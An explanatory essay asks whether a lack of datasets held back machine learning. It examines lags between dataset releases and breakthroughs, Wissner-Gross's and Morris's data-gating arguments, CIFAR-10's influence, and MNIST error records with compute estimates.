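# Datasets that existed long before the methods that exploited them

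## Data, compute and methods, and how to tell which was short

In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of examples used to train or test a program. Several well-known datasets were public for years, and a few for decades, before anyone achieved much with them using neural networks, the family of programs behind nearly all current systems for images, speech and language. They include TIMIT (recordings of people reading sentences aloud), the Penn Treebank (sentences with their grammar marked), Wikipedia and the big collections of scanned books. Too little data, too little computing power or undiscovered methods could have held back progress in the meantime. One popular explanation, the data-gating claim, is that a lack of suitable datasets was the main constraint on advances in AI.

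MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, is a convenient example of how a dataset is organized. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, with a label giving the digit. The most common version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, according to *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook Fairness and Machine Learning. The system learns from the training set, and researchers score it on the test set, whose images it has not seen, because a program that had merely memorized its examples would get a perfect score on those and be useless for anything else. MNIST's creators introduced it in 1998 to showcase neural networks, so it did not have to wait for them. In a table of results from February 1999, which the chapter reproduces, one network already misreads only 0.7% of the test digits. Many networks now misread less than 0.5% of the same images.

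### Training a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the first answers are random too. Training compares each answer with the right one, expresses the error as a single number (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *What is deep learning*, in François Chollet's 2025 textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, describes typical training as tens of passes over thousands of examples.

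Boston University's *Neural Networks I*, a set of course notes, works one such step by hand on a tiny network. The network multiplies its input by 1 and adds 0.5, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, then multiplies by −2 and adds 1. An input of 1 becomes 1.5 and then −2. The right answer is 0, so the loss, defined as half the squared error, is 2. The chain rule of calculus, applied backward from the loss, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each of the four adjustable numbers rose: 4 for the first multiplier, 4 for the 0.5, −3 for the second multiplier and −2 for the final 1. Subtracting a twentieth of each rate from its number gives 0.8, 0.3, −1.85 and 1.1. With these new numbers, the same input produces −0.935, and the loss drops to 0.437.

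The backward run is backpropagation, which finds all the rates with a small multiple of the computation needed for a single run, however many weights there are. The obvious alternative is to nudge each weight in turn and watch the loss, which takes at least one run per weight, or 60 million runs to make one adjustment to a network with 60 million weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) gave backpropagation its classic statement in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, two years before the first TIMIT disc. Since backpropagation was already available, a "missing method" in the 1990s has to mean the refinements that made it work in large networks.

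Simple steps can still add up to a lot of computation. The usual example is AlexNet, the network that won a 2012 contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* calculates how much computation its training took. One forward run on one photograph takes about a billion multiply-and-add steps. Adding the backward run triples that, each step counts as two operations, and training made 90 passes over 1.2 million photographs, for a total of about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. An ordinary quad-core processor of the time managed roughly 0.2 trillion operations a second, so it would have needed at least 37 days without a pause. AlexNet's builders used two graphics cards, each rated at about 1.6 trillion operations a second, and finished in five to six days.

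Manufacturers developed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw computer games. An ordinary processor has a handful of elaborate cores, while a GPU has hundreds or thousands of simple ones. That suits neural networks, because most of the multiplications in a layer do not depend on one another. An image network, for example, applies the same small filter at every position in the picture, and a GPU can process many positions at once. Many slow cores can also do more work than one fast core on the same power. Power use tends to grow with the square of a chip's clock speed, so, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)* explains, the power that runs one fast core can run sixteen cores at a quarter of the speed, which together do four times the work. The consumer card in Dive into Deep Learning's *Hardware* has 16,384 arithmetic units and a peak of 82.6 trillion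 operations a second. At that rate, AlexNet's entire training computation takes a little over two hours.

### Three inputs and the binding constraint

Compute is the amount of calculation available for training a model. A method is the model's design and training procedure, excluding the data and the machines. A method can be as small as the choice of one function inside the network. Many older networks passed their numbers through an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than a quarter. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes across layers, so after eight layers the correction can shrink to 1/65,536 of its size, and the early layers hardly learn. AlexNet used the rule from the worked example (negative becomes zero, positive stays as it is), which has a slope of 1 wherever the number is positive. In a test on small photographs, a network using this rule reached a given training error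 six times faster than one using another of the older functions.

Six times the compute would also have given a sixfold saving of time, which makes it hard to separate the contributions of methods and compute. Data augmentation and pre-training blur the boundary between methods and data. Data augmentation makes extra training examples by altering existing ones, for instance by shifting or bending images. AlexNet's builders cropped and mirrored each photograph in up to 2,048 ways, which partly made up for having fewer photographs, although all the versions still showed the same scene. Pre-training is a first stage of training, usually without labels, that prepares a network for its final task. The network might practice predicting the next word of ordinary text, where the text itself supplies the right answer. It then needs fewer labeled examples for the final task. Pre-training can therefore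 turn material that nobody thought of as a dataset into one.

Textbook accounts of 2012 tend to name joint causes. The older edition of Dive into Deep Learning credits "two key factors", data and hardware, although it also lists training tricks that were missing in the 1990s. The current edition adds methods as a third factor. A DeepLearning.AI lecture, *Why is deep learning taking off*, puts the scale of data and computation first, with new algorithms becoming more important later. These accounts can all be true, but they don't establish which input mattered most at a given moment.

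The binding constraint is the input that, at a given date, would have improved results most if there had been more of it. In an invented example, a team recognizes spoken words from 10,000 recordings. Methods have no natural unit, so the last column counts the hours of research spent on them.

| Starting point | Error | Data doubled | Compute doubled | Research on methods doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
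| 10,000 recordings, 1 day of computing | 20% | 19% | 14% | 17% |
| 10,000 recordings, 16 days of computing | 10% | 6% | 9.8% | 8% |

At the start, compute is by far the binding constraint, and more recordings would help very little. Once compute has grown sixteenfold, doubling it again yields a gain of a fifth of a percentage point, and data is the binding constraint even though the dataset hasn't changed. Whether speech recognition was limited by data therefore depends on the date. The comparison also leaves out price. Ten thousand more recordings might cost far more than another sixteen days on a machine, which would matter to a team with a budget.

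### What it means that the data existed

The lag is the number of years between a dataset's public release and the first neural-network result on it that changed practice. It can't simply be looked up, because "the data existed" can mean that someone had recorded the material, digitized it, or packaged it for learning by choosing examples, attaching labels and setting aside a test set. The phrase can also mean that the collection had become large enough.

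Suppose naturalists taped an archive of birdsong in 1960. A museum digitized the tapes in 1992, a university released 5,000 labeled clips in 2004, and volunteers had expanded the collection to 200,000 clips by 2013. In 2016 a neural network performed so well on the larger collection that ornithologists abandoned their old software. The definition above counts from the release, so the lag is 12 years. Counting from the tapes would give 56 years, from the digital files 24, and from the larger collection 3.

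The longest and shortest estimates of the delay are the least reliable. The 56-year figure is too long, because no program could have learned anything from tapes on a shelf. The 3-year figure is worse, because it is close to circular. We know that the collection became large enough in 2013 only because a method succeeded on it soon afterward, and a better method might have managed with the 5,000 clips of 2004. Anyone who starts the clock when the data became sufficient for the winning method will always find a short wait and conclude that data was the limit.

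Real datasets have the same problem on a smaller scale. Fairness and Machine Learning dates a prototype of TIMIT to December 1988 and an improved release to October 1990. ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs behind the 2012 contest, came out in 2009 with about 5,000 categories and had about 32,000 by the fall of 2011, but "ImageNet" usually refers to the 1,000-category subset from the 2012 contest. AlexNet's lag is three years if counted from the 2009 release and zero if counted from the 2012 subset. The end of the interval is just as uncertain. If an earlier network had matched the ornithologists' software in 2009 and nobody had switched, a looser standard that counted the match would cut the birdsong lag to five years.

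### What follows from an unchanged training set

Scores on a fixed benchmark are better evidence than dates. *Practical methodology*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, notes that a benchmark's rules usually fix the training set and forbid collecting more. Suppose the best error on such a benchmark falls from 10% to 2% over fifteen years. The improvement must have come from changes in compute, methods or both, because the training data stayed the same.

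The inference can fail in two ways. Pre-training can bring in outside data, in which case the training set has not really stayed the same. And researchers who test thousands of systems on one test set may end up tuning to its quirks. Fairness and Machine Learning reports good evidence on this second problem. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, by following the original procedures. Every model did worse on the new images, by about five years' worth of progress, but the models that had done better on the old test sets generally did better on the new ones too. So the improvement was real, even if the exact percentages do not hold for new images.

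More data could still have helped. The team in the table halved its error on the same 10,000 recordings solely by using more compute, but at the end of that run a second 10,000 recordings would still have cut the error from 10% to 6%. We can tell from a record of scores on an unchanged training set that the data was enough for the eventual result, but not whether more data would have produced it sooner. Finding that out requires varying the amount of data. *Practical methodology* recommends training on sets that double in size and plotting the error, because small additions seldom make a visible difference. A historian can do a similar test by training the old method on the new data and measuring how well it performs.

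Researchers also need datasets to find out which methods work best, and such curves would miss a shortage of data for that purpose. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix ran a contest to predict movie ratings, with about 100 million ratings to learn from. The contest established the reputation of a technique called matrix factorization. Researchers had proposed it for search in 1990 and for movie recommendations in 1998, but before the contest they lacked a convincing test to show that it beat its rivals.

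### Overfitting and underfitting

A second diagnostic compares a system's error on the training set with its error on the test set. If the error is low on the training set but much higher on the test set, the model has overfit. It has learned accidents of the training set, which is a sign that there was too little data for the model. Deep Learning with Python's *Fundamentals of ML* gives the example of the word "cherimoya" (a fruit) appearing in only one review, which happens to be negative. A model may then treat the word as a sign of a negative review, a mistake that more reviews would correct. If the error is high even on the training set, the model has underfit, which is a sign that it is too small or was trained too briefly.

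A system with 12% error in training and 13% in testing is underfitting. It performs poorly even on the examples it was trained on, and *Practical methodology* says that in this case there is "no reason to gather more data". The next step is to try a bigger model or a better training procedure. If the errors are 0.5% and 13%, the system is overfitting, and more data is one of the most effective remedies.

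Whether data is short, however, depends on the model as well as the dataset. Deep Learning with Python trains three models on the MNIST digits. The smallest, with no intermediate layers, stops improving early and never overfits, however many passes it makes. One with two intermediate layers of 128 units starts to overfit after eight passes, and one with three layers of 2,048 units starts right away. The same images are more than enough for the smallest model but too few for the largest. Since compute limits the size of model a researcher can train, someone with a slow machine could honestly report that data was plentiful, and a successor with a fast one that it was scarce.

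A high training error can also come from bad labels, or from inputs that lack the information the task requires. Overfitting can be reduced without more data, by using a smaller model or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it relies less on memorized details. Even a fairly small network will reduce its training loss on MNIST when the labels have been randomly shuffled. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* notes that deep networks can typically fit every training example perfectly, so a training error near zero is weak evidence by itself that data was the binding constraint.

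### Too few people trying

Besides data, compute or methods, a field may have been short of people working on the problem. In the 1990s a rival technique, the support vector machine, recognized digits about as well as neural networks did, and *Fairness and Machine Learning* gives this as one reason interest in neural networks dwindled. Enthusiasm for AI in general was also low. Companies had spent heavily on hand-written expert systems in the 1980s and were losing interest by the early 1990s. In computer vision, most researchers designed by hand the features their programs looked for, though *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a core group who kept trying to learn the features instead.

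A shortage of people is hard to tell from a shortage of methods, because the record shows the same gap whether nobody looked for a method or many people looked and failed. Shortages of data and compute can also cause a shortage of people. Researchers left neural networks partly because the results were unimpressive, which was partly due to small datasets and slow machines. The most telling case would be a solution that used only ideas, hardware and data that had been available for years. Even then, one would need to know how many people had been looking before attributing the delay to the difficulty of the idea.

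## Counts of years that point to data as the limit

The best-known argument for data gating is about a page long. In 2016 the website Edge asked its contributors for the most interesting recent scientific news. The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross answered in *Datasets Over Algorithms* that datasets, not algorithms, might be the main limit on progress toward human-level AI. As evidence, he listed six well-publicized advances and gave the ages of the algorithm and the dataset at the time of each.

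| Advance | Algorithm | Age | Dataset | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994: human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | Hidden Markov model (a statistical model of sequences) | 10 years | *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts, spoken aloud | 3 years |
| 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout (a way of searching through moves) | 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 years |
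| 2005: Google translates Arabic and Chinese into English | Statistical machine translation | 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web and news pages | 0 years |
| 2011: IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts (several models whose answers a further model weighs) | 20 years | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and two sister sites of Wikipedia | 1 year |
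| 2014: Google's GoogLeNet nears human accuracy at classifying photographs | Convolutional neural network | 25 years | ImageNet | 4 years |
| 2015: Google DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | Q-learning (trial and error with a score) | 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games | 2 years |
| Mean | | 18.2 years | | 2.7 years |

In all six rows, the dataset is newer than the algorithm. If each were equally likely to come last, that would happen once in 64 times. An advance needs both, so whichever came last is more likely to have held it back. On these dates, ImageNet appeared 21 years after the convolutional network, and the advance followed only four years later. Wissner-Gross suggested that the key algorithms are often "latent" in old papers until a large, good dataset brings them out, and that putting datasets first might speed up breakthroughs tenfold. He hedged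 all of this with "might" and "perhaps". *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Quanto, 2016), a summary for data scientists that shares his title, opens with the two averages and adds "if true" further down.

The essay also includes a prediction that, given the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long creative pieces, complete standardized exams or even pass the Turing test within a few years. Language models now do all three, and they learned mostly from text people had written for other purposes, which is evidence for the prediction. But they use the transformer, a network design Google published in 2017, and far more computing power than any language model used in 2016.

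### When the clock starts

The Watson row counts the dataset as one year old because it dates the documents from their last update. Wikipedia opened in 2001, however, and Project Gutenberg, a collection of free electronic books, in 1971. Counting from Wikipedia's launch makes the dataset 10 years old and raises the column's mean to 4.2 years. Counting from Project Gutenberg's makes it 40 years old and, because the table has only six rows, more than triples the mean, to 9.2 years. Algorithms are then only twice as old as datasets on average, instead of nearly seven times as old. Neither launch date is obviously right, since an encyclopedia a few months old would have been of little use to Watson. The median rises only from 2.5 years to 3.5 with either date, so the datasets still look young by that measure.

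Wissner-Gross dated Watson's documents from their newest version but the algorithms from their oldest ancestor. In five of the six rows, he describes the system as using a "variant" of the old algorithm. GoogLeNet was a new design in 2014, and dating that row from the new design instead of the first convolutional network lowers the algorithms' mean from 18.2 years to 14. If all five variants had been new in the year they succeeded (an extreme assumption), the mean would be 2.3 years, slightly less than the figure for datasets. Some variants differ only slightly from the original, but a small change, such as replacing the function inside each layer, can make an old idea work.

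Only the last two rows clearly concern neural networks, so the table has at most two cases of the lag as defined earlier. One of those rows lists GoogLeNet, but AlexNet had already changed practice in image recognition two years before, in 2012.

### Speech recognition in 1994

The first row has a worse problem, because the advance it lists didn't happen. In 1994, computers could not recognize spontaneous speech as well as people could, and the dataset in that row is mostly recordings of people reading newspaper sentences aloud.

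The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested the leading systems a few months earlier. In *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues report that the best system in the main comparison got 11.7% of the words wrong on read *Wall Street Journal* sentences. The only team to enter a spontaneous version, in which journalists made up similar sentences as they dictated, got 19.1% wrong. The lowest error on spontaneous speech was 3.3%, on answerable questions about air travel, which may be the closest to what Wissner-Gross had in mind. But those systems only had to handle queries to a database of flights between 46 cities, and researchers had recorded separate material for that task.

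In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) reported that three strong recognizers averaged 12.6% of words wrong on one set of *Wall Street Journal* sentences, against 2.6% for native listeners. On Switchboard, a 1992 collection of telephone conversations on set topics, a strong recognizer got 43% wrong and human transcribers about 4%. Much of the difficulty came from the way people talk when they are not reading. In one experiment, speakers held a conversation and later read its transcript aloud, and the machine's error rate on the same words fell from 52.6% to 28.8%. In the official evaluation of fall 1997, six teams' systems still got 35.1% to 42.5% of words wrong on Switchboard calls, according to results listed by ISIP, a speech research institute.

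The claim became defensible about twenty years later. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) credit deep learning with cutting the Switchboard error rate from 14% to under 6% within a few years. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) ran an informal Turing test in which people tried to tell a machine's transcription errors from a person's.

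Moving the row to 2017 and dating it from Switchboard's release raises the dataset's age from 3 years to 25 and the original mean to 6.3. The 25-year figure somewhat overstates the wait, because the teams of 2017 also trained on larger and newer collections of calls. Deleting the row instead would change little, leaving means of 19.8 years for algorithms and 2.6 for datasets. The correction adds a dataset that was public for decades before machines did well on it, a kind of case the original table lacks.

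### Why the datasets look young

Such cases are missing partly because of how Wissner-Gross collected the rows. He started from famous successes and looked back, and a dataset enters that kind of count only once somebody has succeeded with it. Suppose ten datasets came out in 2000, two of them led to an advance in 2003, and the other eight had led to nothing by 2016. The average wait is 3 years if only the two successes are counted, but at least 13.4 years if all ten are. Selection also shortens the waits in the algorithm column, since many old algorithms have never had a famous success. The comparison between the columns may therefore be more reliable than his figure of three years.

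A dataset can also be young because the people with the method ordered it. SRI International, a research institute, recorded the 1993 batch of *Wall Street Journal* speech under contract, to train and test the systems that Pallett and colleagues scored. Google gathered its own text for translation in the same year it used it. When data is made for an existing method, its recent date doesn't by itself show that a shortage of data had delayed the work.

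Data might still have been the limit if the datasets were expensive or took years to build. To find out, one would need to know when researchers first wanted each dataset, what it would have cost them, and how long it took to produce. The table has none of this information.

Wissner-Gross also does not give the age of the hardware for any of the six advances. This omission is serious for Deep Blue. IBM designed special chips for the machine, which examined some 200 million positions a second, while the grandmaster games mainly helped it choose moves in the opening. It is hard to believe that a lack of those games had been holding computer chess back. In most of the other cases, too, the hardware was probably only a few years old, because laboratories replace their computers every few years. By the reasoning that makes data the limit, hardware would then be the limit as well.

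### Four breakthroughs in language models

Later versions of the argument match breakthroughs to datasets and give no averages. *Why LLM Advancements Have Slowed* (2024) recounts the history of machine learning through the datasets MNIST, ImageNet and Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The AI researcher Jack Morris made a fuller case in 2025, in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He counts four breakthroughs that led to current language models and links each to a new source of data.

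- Deep neural networks took off with AlexNet in 2012 and learned from ImageNet.
- Transformers, from 2017, learned from the text of the web.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Morris dates to an OpenAI paper of 2022, learned from people's judgments of which answers were good.
- Reasoning models, from 2024, learned from "verifiers", programs such as calculators and compilers that can check whether an answer is right.

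He argues that the underlying ideas all existed in the 1990s or earlier. The loss that language models minimize goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the kind of reinforcement learning behind the last two items dates to 1992. If nobody had invented AlexNet or the transformer, some other design would probably have learned from the same data. He concludes that researchers hoping for a fifth breakthrough should look for new data.

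A count of years on this list would give a different result from Wissner-Gross's. OpenAI paid for its human judgments when it needed them, and ImageNet was three years old in 2012. But the web had been public for a quarter of a century by 2017, and calculators and compilers are older still. They became useful for training only once language models gave right answers often enough to learn from. Morris also writes that AlexNet "unlocked" ImageNet and that transformers "unlocked" training on the internet, which implies that the data was already there. At least the second and fourth items therefore seem to have been delayed by a lack of methods or computing power.

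Morris supports his claim that the design of the network matters little by citing an attempt to match BERT, Google's 2018 language model, without using a transformer. He says that after a year or so of adjustments, the new model performed about equally well on the same data. He gives no title, but *Pretraining Without Attention* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) fits the description. A transformer uses attention, which computes afresh, for every pair of words in a passage, how much one should influence the other. Wang and colleagues replaced attention with a state-space model, in which the influence depends only on how far apart the words are. They kept model size and the amount of training equal, and scored the results on GLUE, a standard set of language tests.

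| Model | Score after 11 billion tokens | Score after 29 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (BERT) | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| State-space model, plain | 77.2 | 79.8 |
| State-space model with gating | 83.3 | 84.8 |

The plain replacement scored much worse, and caught up only when the researchers added gating, in which one stream of numbers multiplies another and so can suppress it or let it through. On the same text, this change of method raised the score by 6.1 points, while training the plain model more than twice as long raised it by 2.6. Morris reads the eventual tie at 83.3 as a hint that a dataset sets an upper bound on what any model can learn from it. But 83.3 was not an upper bound, because both models improved with longer training, and the gated one reached 85.8 after 97 billion tokens.

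It is also doubtful that another design could have replaced the transformer in 2018. Morris names the LSTM, a recurrent network (one that reads text a word at a time), as a possible substitute, but according to Wang and colleagues, recurrent networks had not improved as well with more data or compute. State-space models came later and also had to be invented.

Mihai's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* reports a better example for Morris's side, from a lecture by the computer vision researcher Alexei Efros. Efros's group had used nearest neighbor to guess where photographs were taken. This method finds the most similar photographs in a large collection and copies their locations. Researchers at Google then did better with a neural network, but they had also used more photographs. Efros, who was reviewing their paper, asked them to run nearest neighbor on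 the larger collection, and it did about as well as the network. This comparison holds the data fixed and changes only the method, which a count of years can't do. In that task, at that date, the improvement came from the additional photographs. Efros limits the point to "this particular setting", and looking up similar pictures is unusually well suited to recognizing places.

Both men see video as the great untapped source of data. Morris cites a figure of 500 hours uploaded to YouTube every minute, which comes to about 82 years of footage a day. He expects Google to train on it as soon as models become efficient enough or computers "beefy enough". In 2025, then, he saw video as an existing dataset whose use was limited by methods and compute.

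### CIFAR-10 and the value of a small dataset

Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025), in *How small is big enough?*, studied what open labeled datasets contributed to deep learning, using interviews, a survey and citation records instead of dates. Their main case is CIFAR-10, 60,000 small color photographs in ten categories, released by the University of Toronto in 2009. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wanted reliable labels for part of a collection of 80 million web images, so in August 2008 he had the students at a summer school do the labeling. Alex Krizhevsky, who helped write the students' instructions, went on to build AlexNet with Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. AlexNet's breakthrough came only three years after the dataset because largely the same people produced both.

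Souza and colleagues interviewed seven people, five of them with links to CIFAR, the Canadian research institute that ran the summer school and gave the dataset its name. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, said that researchers working on CIFAR-10 had found tricks for training deeper networks, which Krizhevsky then applied to ImageNet. Rob Fergus, who helped create the 80-million-image collection, was not sure AlexNet would have happened without it. MNIST was too easy by then, and ImageNet was too big for testing ideas quickly, but "every student can run CIFAR-10 on their laptop".

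This is good evidence that the right dataset can speed up the search for methods, as the Netflix ratings did, but it is poor evidence that images were scarce, because ImageNet came out in the same year with far more of them. Researchers wanted a smaller set because each experiment on ImageNet took too much computing. Souza and colleagues describe training data as the first significant bottleneck from the 1990s onward, and computing power as another that lasted until the 2010s. But they mainly argue that open datasets allowed neural networks to reach their potential once computing power was no longer a major problem.

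The survey went to researchers whose papers mentioned the CIFAR datasets, and 295 replied, a response rate of 9.4%. Of these, 76% considered CIFAR-10 very or extremely important for deep learning, though people who had based papers on the dataset were likely to think so.

Souza and colleagues analyzed citations to 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022 that used labeled datasets. They compared papers from the same year, field and type of publication, and adjusted for factors such as the number of authors and references. From 2010 to 2014, papers that named only CIFAR-10 received about twice as many patent citations as papers using other datasets, and 64% more scientific citations. After 2014, the advantage in scientific citations disappeared, while the advantage in patent citations shrank to 44% and became statistically weaker. Papers that combined CIFAR-10 with other datasets had no clear advantage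 in patent citations in either period.

Citations measure attention, and able researchers may have preferred CIFAR-10. Souza and colleagues call their study "primarily descriptive" and say it can hardly establish cause. They could identify a paper's datasets only from its title, abstract and keywords, and they did not manage to interview the dataset's creators. The institute helped fund the work, and Geuna is a fellow there.

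Before dropping unsuitable papers from their sample, the researchers found 264 datasets in use, but four of them (ImageNet, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes) accounted for 63% of the papers. A history of breakthroughs would draw on those four and leave out most of the other 260, whatever their quality or age. The researchers also removed the 23 most-cited papers as outliers, because they considered breakthroughs of that size not comparable with ordinary work. If CIFAR-10 mattered mainly because it helped a few people toward a few such breakthroughs, as Bengio and Fergus believe, the regressions would miss most of its effect.

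## MNIST: handwritten digits

MNIST's training images have stayed the same since the mid-1990s, while the lowest test error has fallen from 0.7% to about 0.2%, so the improvement cannot have come from a larger collection. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, did well on MNIST from the beginning. A cruder design, the large deep network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, set a record only in 2010, using a training procedure from the 1980s and a graphics card.

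### How a group at AT&T made MNIST

MNIST was at least the third collection of digits that researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories tried. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recall starting with 1,200 digits written by twelve friends. Programs soon got more than 99% of the test digits right, so the group dropped the set as too easy. The group then developed its early convolutional networks on 9,071 digits cut from zip codes on US mail. Only 7,064 of these were for training, and the researchers soon felt "starved for training data". The test set was also too small, because an error rate of 3% meant only 60 mistakes, few enough for luck to affect a comparison.

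The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then issued a far larger collection on two CD-ROMs and held a contest. Many entrants misread fewer than 1% of the digits they had held back from the training data but did much worse on the official test. Census workers had written the training digits, while the test digits came from uncooperative high school students.

The AT&T group mixed the two sources to make MNIST, whose M stands for "modified". They put the digits of 250 students in the training set and those of another 250 in the test set, then added digits from Census workers to bring each set to 60,000. They also scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centered it in the 28-by-28 image. They kept only 10,000 of the 60,000 test images, perhaps because, as Yadav and Bottou (2019) suggest in *Cold Case*, the full set was annoyingly slow to handle on the computers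 of the time. Bottou had worked on the original comparisons. *Cold Case* dates MNIST's creation to 1994 and its release to 1998.

When MNIST was released, its creators already had a method that worked on it, the convolutional network. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 60,000 weights that misread 0.8% of the test digits. A commercial system built around it was already reading millions of bank checks a month.

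Training LeNet-5 took two to three days on one 200 MHz processor. In 1989, according to LeCun and colleagues, a network that complex would have taken several weeks to train and needed more data than they had. When they trained it on 15,000, 30,000 and then all 60,000 MNIST images, the results suggested that even more data would help. After training, it misread about 0.35% of the training digits but 0.95% of the test digits, a sign of mild overfitting. When they added 540,000 copies of the training images, shifted, stretched or slanted at random, the test error fell to 0.8%.

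### Fourteen years of records

*The MNIST Database*, kept by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists most of the results below. A committee is a group of networks whose answers are averaged.

| Year | System | Changes to the training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Support vector machine | Simple distortions | 0.8% |
| 1998 | LeNet-5 | Simple distortions | 0.8% |
| 1998 | Three smaller convolutional networks combined | Simple distortions | 0.7% |
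| 2002 | Support vector machine | Shifts of up to two pixels | 0.56% |
| 2003 | Convolutional network | Elastic deformation | 0.40% |
| 2006 | Convolutional network with pre-training | Elastic deformation | 0.39% |
| 2010 | Large plain network | Elastic deformation | 0.35% |
| 2011 | Committee of 7 large plain networks | Elastic deformation | 0.31% |
| 2011 | Committee of 7 convolutional networks | Elastic deformation | 0.27% |
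| 2012 | Committee of 35 convolutional networks | Elastic deformation | 0.23% |

Every system in the table learned from altered copies of the images, either alongside the originals or instead of them, so the training material changed even though the dataset did not. Results without altered copies give a cleaner measure of what methods and compute contributed. On the same list, the error rates of convolutional networks trained only on the originals fell from 0.95% in 1998 to 0.60% in 2006 and 0.53% in 2009, with new training methods used for the later two. Yadav and Bottou trained a 2014 design only on the originals and got an error rate of 0.37%, so methods and compute alone cut the error by more than half.

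Altered copies also helped support vector machines, the main rival to neural networks. A support vector machine draws its boundary between classes from a few critical training examples. In *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines*, Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1996) altered copies of only those examples, which saves much computation. This line of work led to the record that DeCoste and Schölkopf (2002) set in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines*.

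By then neural networks were out of fashion. In 2000 the organizers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, pointed out that the term "neural networks" in a paper's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) opens with this story and reports the result that regained the MNIST record for neural networks.

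### Elastic deformation

Simple distortions change the whole digit in the same way, for instance by rotating or widening it. Simard and his coauthors wanted to imitate the small, uncontrolled movements of hand muscles, which bend one part of a stroke but not another.

Their program first gives each pixel a random horizontal and a random vertical displacement, each between −1 and 1. It then blurs the displacements, replacing each with a weighted average of its neighbors, so that nearby pixels move together and the image isn't scrambled. Finally, it multiplies them all by a constant that sets how strongly the digit bends. With too little blurring the digit breaks up, and with too much the whole digit slides in one direction. A blur about four pixels wide worked best.

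A pixel's displacement determines where in the old image it gets its new gray level. This location usually falls between pixels. In an example from the paper, it is 1.75 pixels to the right and half a pixel down, among four pixels with values of 3 and 7 in the upper row and 5 and 9 in the lower. Three quarters of the way from 3 to 7 is 6, and three quarters of the way from 5 to 9 is 8. The location is halfway between the rows, so the new gray level is 7.

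Simard and colleagues trained a plain neural network with one intermediate layer of 800 units on original and distorted MNIST images. It misread 1.6% of the test digits after training on the original images, 1.1% with simple distortions and 0.7% with elastic ones. A convolutional network misread 0.6% with simple distortions and 0.4% with elastic ones. They concluded that MNIST is too small for most algorithms to generalize from properly, and that the distortions add relevant information missing from the original images.

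### A large plain network on a graphics card

Few people expected much from making the plain network deeper, because the corrections to the weights get smaller as they are passed back through the layers. Researchers in the 2000s often avoided this problem by pre-training one layer at a time. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether plain deep networks really failed or only needed longer training.

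They built five plain networks with two to nine intermediate layers. The best had layers of 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 500 units, followed by ten outputs, one per digit. It had 12.11 million weights, about 200 times as many as LeNet-5.

1. The program set every weight to a random number between −0.05 and 0.05.
2. At the start of each pass, it bent all 60,000 training images afresh. It combined elastic deformation with stretching and with rotation or slanting by up to 15 degrees, or half that for 1s and 7s, which are easy to confuse.
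3. It showed the network one image at a time and used ordinary backpropagation to adjust the weights after each. The adjustments became smaller from pass to pass.
4. It checked progress on the original, unbent training images. These could serve as a check because the network practically never trained on them in that form.
5. The researchers kept the version that did best on this check and scored it on the test set.

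None of the steps needed an idea newer than 2003. LeNet-5 had even used the same function inside each unit, a stretched S-shaped curve. Its maximum slope is about 1.14, compared with 0.25 for the older function described earlier, so corrections fade less as they pass back through the network.

The network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, and its second choice was correct for 30 of those. Cireşan and colleagues put the number of individual weight changes at more than 10¹⁵ per network. For the largest one, that works out to about 1,400 passes through the 60,000 training digits, compared with 20 for LeNet-5. The digits were distorted differently on each pass, which produced over 80 million variations.

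### How long it would have taken on older machines

The largest network trained for 114.5 hours on one graphics card, which ran it about 40 times faster than the computer's processor. The processor would have needed 114.5 × 40 = 4,580 hours, or a little over six months. The researchers say processor cores had been "at least 20 times slower" when the first plain networks were tried on MNIST. On one of those older cores, the same training would have taken 91,600 hours, or more than ten years.

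| Weights | Test error | Graphics card | Processor of 2010 | Processor of the late 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 million | 0.49% | 23.4 hours | 39 days | 2.1 years |
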